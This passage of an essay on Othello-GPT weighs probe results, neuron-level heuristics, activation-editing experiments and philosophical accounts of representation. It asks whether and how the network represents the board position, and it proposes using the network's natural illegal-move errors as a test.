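A simple record of the moves can't explain the probe results. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out which discs have changed colour. The predictors received a summary of whether anyone had played on a square, which player it was and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. Garg then compared these predictors with probes on Othello-GPT's activations:

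| Source of the prediction | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without colour changes | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe | 74% | 99% |
| Non-linear probe | 89% | 98% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than the summary, so its score is no evidence that the network works out colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between the summary and a perfect score. The activations contain the results of the colour changes in a form that is very easy to read, though they may also contain the moves.

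Yuan and Søgaard looked for the board in a different way, using seven language models, including T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. When they trained the models on all the synthetic games, the top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They then searched for a linear map W that would turn one model's last-layer activations, F₁, into another's, F₂:

W F₁ ≈ F₂

The match was often close. In one test with GPT-2 and BART, the cosine similarity was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a model of the board than the earlier probes. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and the models' top predictions on synthetic games were illegal 24% to 38% of the time. The comparison also doesn't use board states, and the models received the same lists of moves, so their activations could be similar because they encode the moves in similar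 ways.

### Many local rules

The fourth candidate, a collection of local facts, has the most support from studies of individual neurons. Lin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the neurons from that analysis. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the readings for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is rough because it ignores whose discs were on B4 and C4. If the move to A4 was legal because of some other line, the rule can give the wrong result, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

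Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation by applying up to four tests in sequence, such as whether the disc on E2 belongs to the current player. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the network uses these neurons. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they chose two patterns of discs that make the move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons that the trees associated with the first pattern. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when only the first pattern was on the board, and by 0.031 when only the second was. So the neurons respond to particular lines, but the network usually still predicted the move, so other components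 support it too.

The network therefore represents some local facts, but this doesn't show that it lacks a representation of the position. The trees test the discs on individual squares, and the neurons could all be using the same representations of those squares. If each neuron instead computed its own line directly from the moves, editing the representation of one square should affect some of the lines through it and not others. But after Nanda and colleagues' edits, the network averaged only about 0.1 errors over the whole set of legal moves, so the neurons seem to share one representation of each square.

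How the network works out the position is also a separate question from what the result is about. If a clerk updates a seating plan using hundreds of rough rules, it is still a seating plan, though knowing the rules helps predict where it will be wrong. Singh and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Maar, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules of this kind. The "bag of heuristics" is therefore probably not the network's only method.

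### A shared code for the squares

The code for the board also has more structure than 64 unrelated readings. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that uses one vector for each square and one for each possible state of a square:

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is the vector for square s, f_c is the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. The probe's output for each square is the state with the highest score. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using just over half as many adjustable numbers as a set of separate linear probes. This suggests that the representations of "mine" on all squares have something in common.

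When Lee and colleagues plotted the square vectors, the arrangement roughly followed the rows and columns of the board. It isn't clear that the network uses this arrangement. A probe could learn similar vectors for neighbouring squares just because their states tend to be related. In 1,000 tests, edits based on the vectors produced almost no errors, but they changed what was on a square, not how the squares were arranged. Lee and colleagues also tried many strengths for each edit, which probably made the results look better.

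These results all concern networks trained on random legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that in an earlier study by Vafa and colleagues, a network trained on championship games made inconsistent predictions for the same position. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The case that this network represents the position is therefore much weaker.

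Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe, which tests how easily a network learns new rules about states, also gave weak results for Othello. One explanation is that the network groups positions partly by their legal next moves. But the probe trains the network further on only 100 examples, so a poor score could also mean that this training doesn't make good use of the board code, even though the original network does.

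### Replacing the whole board

Edits to one or two squares leave most of the activations unchanged, including anything they contain about the moves. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, made a more drastic change to a copy of the network that he had trained on 5 million random games. His linear probe gives readings r from a list of activations x, using a matrix W. To insert another position, he chose the readings r′ that it should produce and worked backwards:

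r = Wx

x′ = W⁺r′

W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, a standard way to get from outputs back to a suitable input. Baldwin replaced all the activations for the latest move at one layer with x′, which he calculated from the new position alone.

Baldwin tested about 28,000 of these edits, each inserting a position from one game into another. The edits worked best after layers 4 and 5. In his example, the network gave clearly more probability to moves that were legal on the inserted board, though it didn't spread the probability evenly, as it normally would. If he made the edit too early, the later layers mostly restored the real position, and if he made it too late, it erased what the network had already computed about the legal moves.

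This is good evidence that the position is an intermediate step, not just something a probe can find. A move's legality depends on combinations of squares, which can't be computed by multiplying the square readings by a matrix. The layers after the edit must therefore have computed the legal moves from the squares. The evidence is incomplete, because attention heads in these layers could still read the real game from the activations for earlier moves.

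### One list of moves, two positions

A list of moves determines one position only if the rules are fixed, as they were in the experiments so far. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two sets of rules at once. One pair of games was ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, in which only the discs at the two ends change colour when a player encloses a row of three or more. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different positions.

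The network used nearly the same directions for both boards. A direction that a probe found for one game worked almost as well for editing the other. A separate signal, which develops mainly in layers 4 and 5, marks the squares whose state differs between the two games and affects which rules the prediction follows. Chawla and colleagues measured the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one of the games. When the list of moves so far fitted both games, 48% of this probability went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the signal one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing it the other way reduced it to 1%.

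The board code therefore resembles Cummins's chess matrix more than a smoke alarm's signal. The network can reuse the code for positions in different games, and part of what the code records stays the same across them.

The experiment also shows that "the position the moves produced" doesn't always refer to a single position. During training, the program that generated each game followed one set of rules, so there was a definite position even when the moves so far fitted both sets. But an experimenter could type in such a list of moves without having either game in mind, and then there may be no single position that the network's activations are supposed to match.

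### What the accounts imply

If shared structure alone determines content, the activations fit too many things. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, and the rules are the same in every direction. The activations therefore fit the board in at least four ways, three of which put most of the squares in the wrong place. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with scrambled move names. The two board codes had nothing obvious in common, but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with about 0.68 for random codes. So the structure depends little on which name goes with which square.

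The requirement that the network exploit the structure narrows down what the structure could represent. The reading for C5 affects the probability of the move called C5, not its mirror image, so the later layers link each reading to the name of a move. But people decided which square "C5" names, and nothing in the network distinguishes the squares of a wooden board from any other 64 things with the same relations between them.

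An account based on information and use assigns different contents to different parts of the network. The middle layers represent what is on each square, the neurons in layers 5 and 6 represent patterns along lines, and the layers near the output represent legal moves. These contents are compatible because the network can use one to compute the next. The order isn't strict, however. Nanda and colleagues found that legal moves could sometimes be read from the network before its representation of the board was complete.

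The training account has to explain why the activations would be about the position when the loss depended only on the moves. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view would look at how the activations helped reduce the loss. The program that generated the random games had to track the position to determine which moves were legal, so the position was a hidden cause of the training data, like the infection behind a patient's symptoms. Information about the position helped the network predict the moves, which is a good reason to count the position as what the activations represent.

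On this account, the target is the position under the rules the generator followed, even if they differ from the official rules. If a programming mistake had made the generator play NoMidFlip, a network trained on its games would be correct when it matched the NoMidFlip board. Someone who thinks the designers' intention determines the target would say the network was wrong about Othello.

Baldwin gives an example in which changing the colour of the disc on A1 leaves all the legal moves the same, so a mistake about A1 would not increase the loss on that turn. If training gave the activations the function of tracking the whole position, the network might be as accurate about discs like this one as about any other, but it could be less accurate about them if the activations' function is only to support the next prediction. An experimenter could test this by sorting the probe's errors according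 to whether the disc affects the current legal moves. The result wouldn't be decisive, because a disc that makes no difference now may matter a few moves later.

If downstream use determines what a representation is about, the neurons that respond to lines matter most. They need information about whether a square is empty and, if it isn't, whether its disc belongs to the current player. This use makes each reading about one square, and the readings together give the position. The training account largely agrees, because training shaped the readings and the neurons together. But the line neurons don't need information about whether a disc is black or white.

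The last account lets the interpreter choose the target. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) chooses the dynamics of the game and adds "bridge principles", such as the convention that links each move token to a square. Someone studying how people record games might choose the list of moves instead. But the interpreter can't choose how well the activations fit the target or which edits will change the predictions.

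The evidence suggests that the Othello-GPT trained on random games represents the board position, square by square, relative to the current player. Most accounts of representation are compatible with this conclusion, though they differ on what makes the position the thing represented.

### Two contents or two descriptions?

"Mine" and "black" might seem to be two descriptions of the same content, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. The network has this information too. Baldwin found that a linear probe could read the next player's colour from the activations with more than 99% accuracy.

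The difference shows up if the network gets the turn wrong. When black has no legal move, white plays again, but the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. Suppose this happens, and the activations indicate that black plays next and put all of black's discs in the "mine" category. If "mine" means "belongs to the player whose turn it is", the reading for every filled square is wrong. If it means "black" whenever the activations indicate that black plays next, every square is right and only the turn is wrong. The two descriptions have different contents because they give different conditions for a correct representation.

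The directions are better interpreted as representing "mine" and "yours" than black and white. The line neurons depend on information about which discs belong to the player about to move, so a "mine" signal helps them only if it correctly identifies those discs. Another of Baldwin's experiments supports this interpretation: when he reversed the signal for the next player's colour in an early layer, the later layers largely rebuilt the board with "mine" and "yours" swapped. If the directions simply recorded disc colours, reversing that signal shouldn't have affected them.

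### Errors that experimenters cause

If the target is still the position the listed moves produced, Li and colleagues' edits created errors in Cummins's sense, because the later layers used the altered position as the current one when it wasn't. The predictions still fitted the altered boards, and the network didn't malfunction, just as a chess program doesn't malfunction if someone changes the value of CURRENT_POSITION.

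Someone who thinks the user determines the target could object that the edited activations were correct for the experimenter's purpose, since she wanted predictions for the altered board. This objection is more convincing for the network's output, which she can use however she likes, than for its internal activations, because their role in the computation had not changed.

Some of Li and colleagues' edits produced activations for board positions that can't arise in a game. No past target could have matched the content of those activations, so the content of a whole-board pattern can't simply be whatever that pattern successfully represented during training. This gives Cummins some support, but a theory based on past use can also explain it if training fixes how the network reads each square and a new combination of readings then represents a new position.

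Some of Baldwin's edits had unintended effects. In the A1 example, he tried to turn the corner disc from white to black, which should not have changed the legal moves. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also turned the disc on B2 black. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board he had intended but illegal on the board the probe now showed.

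A similar thing happened when Baldwin reversed the next player's colour. The network gave a high probability to two moves that were illegal on the board he expected, and the probe showed that it had rebuilt some squares incorrectly. These cases are better evidence than an edit that works as planned, because Baldwin hadn't adjusted the edit to produce those particular wrong boards. However, they still depend on activations he had disturbed.

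### Errors in ordinary games

The most useful error would occur in an ordinary game, without any edit to the network's activations. The network would predict an illegal move, the probe would show an incorrect board on which that move was legal, and correcting the board in the activations would correct the prediction. There doesn't seem to be a published collection of such cases for Othello-GPT.

Cao and colleagues study how illegal moves appear in the activations, but they don't check whether those moves fit a wrong board. They divide illegal moves into moves to occupied squares, moves that enclose no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish these types from legal moves and from each other. A change in the size of the steps between successive activations also gave some warning of an illegal move, with a score of about 0.68, where 0.5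 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Matching errors would help distinguish a probe that reads the network's representation of the board from one that works out the position itself from a record of the moves. Both could be right nearly every time, so high accuracy can't separate them. But when the network predicted an illegal move, the second kind of probe would still tend to show the real board, and nothing would lead it to show the particular wrong board that fitted the illegal move. If a probe repeatedly showed that wrong board, the best explanation would be that the probe and the later layers were both reading the network's mistaken representation.

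The model's natural errors would also help decide between the candidates. A disc that the model represents incorrectly can explain an illegal prediction, especially if the same disc affects several predicted moves and correcting it fixes them all. An accurate record of the input moves can't by itself explain the error, because those moves are correct.

These errors are rare, but a computer can easily generate enough games to study them. In Garg's 1,000 random games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions. At that rate, about 30,000 games would contain 1,000 illegal predictions. Late positions are a good place to look for them because the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58 in Cao and colleagues' tests.

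Passes are another good place to look for predictions that match a wrong board. Garg found that the top prediction was illegal 1.33% of the time after a pass, compared with 0.06% overall. When black has to pass, a network that treats it as black's turn has no legal move to predict, so its prediction can't match the wrong board. But if the mistake lasts until the next turn, the network may predict moves that would be legal on a board with most of the discs assigned to the wrong player.

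The championship network predicts illegal moves far more often, about 5% of the time. But the best probe for it misread 9.4% of squares, so many wrong readings could be the probe's mistakes rather than the network's. Even with a good probe, an illegal move will sometimes fit a wrong board by chance. A fair test would compare correcting the wrong square in the network's representation with making an equally large change to another square, and check that only the correction fixes the prediction.

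Some illegal moves will probably fail this test. If the probe shows the real board and correcting other readings makes no difference, the activations may represent the position correctly, with the mistake occurring when later layers compute the legal moves from it.
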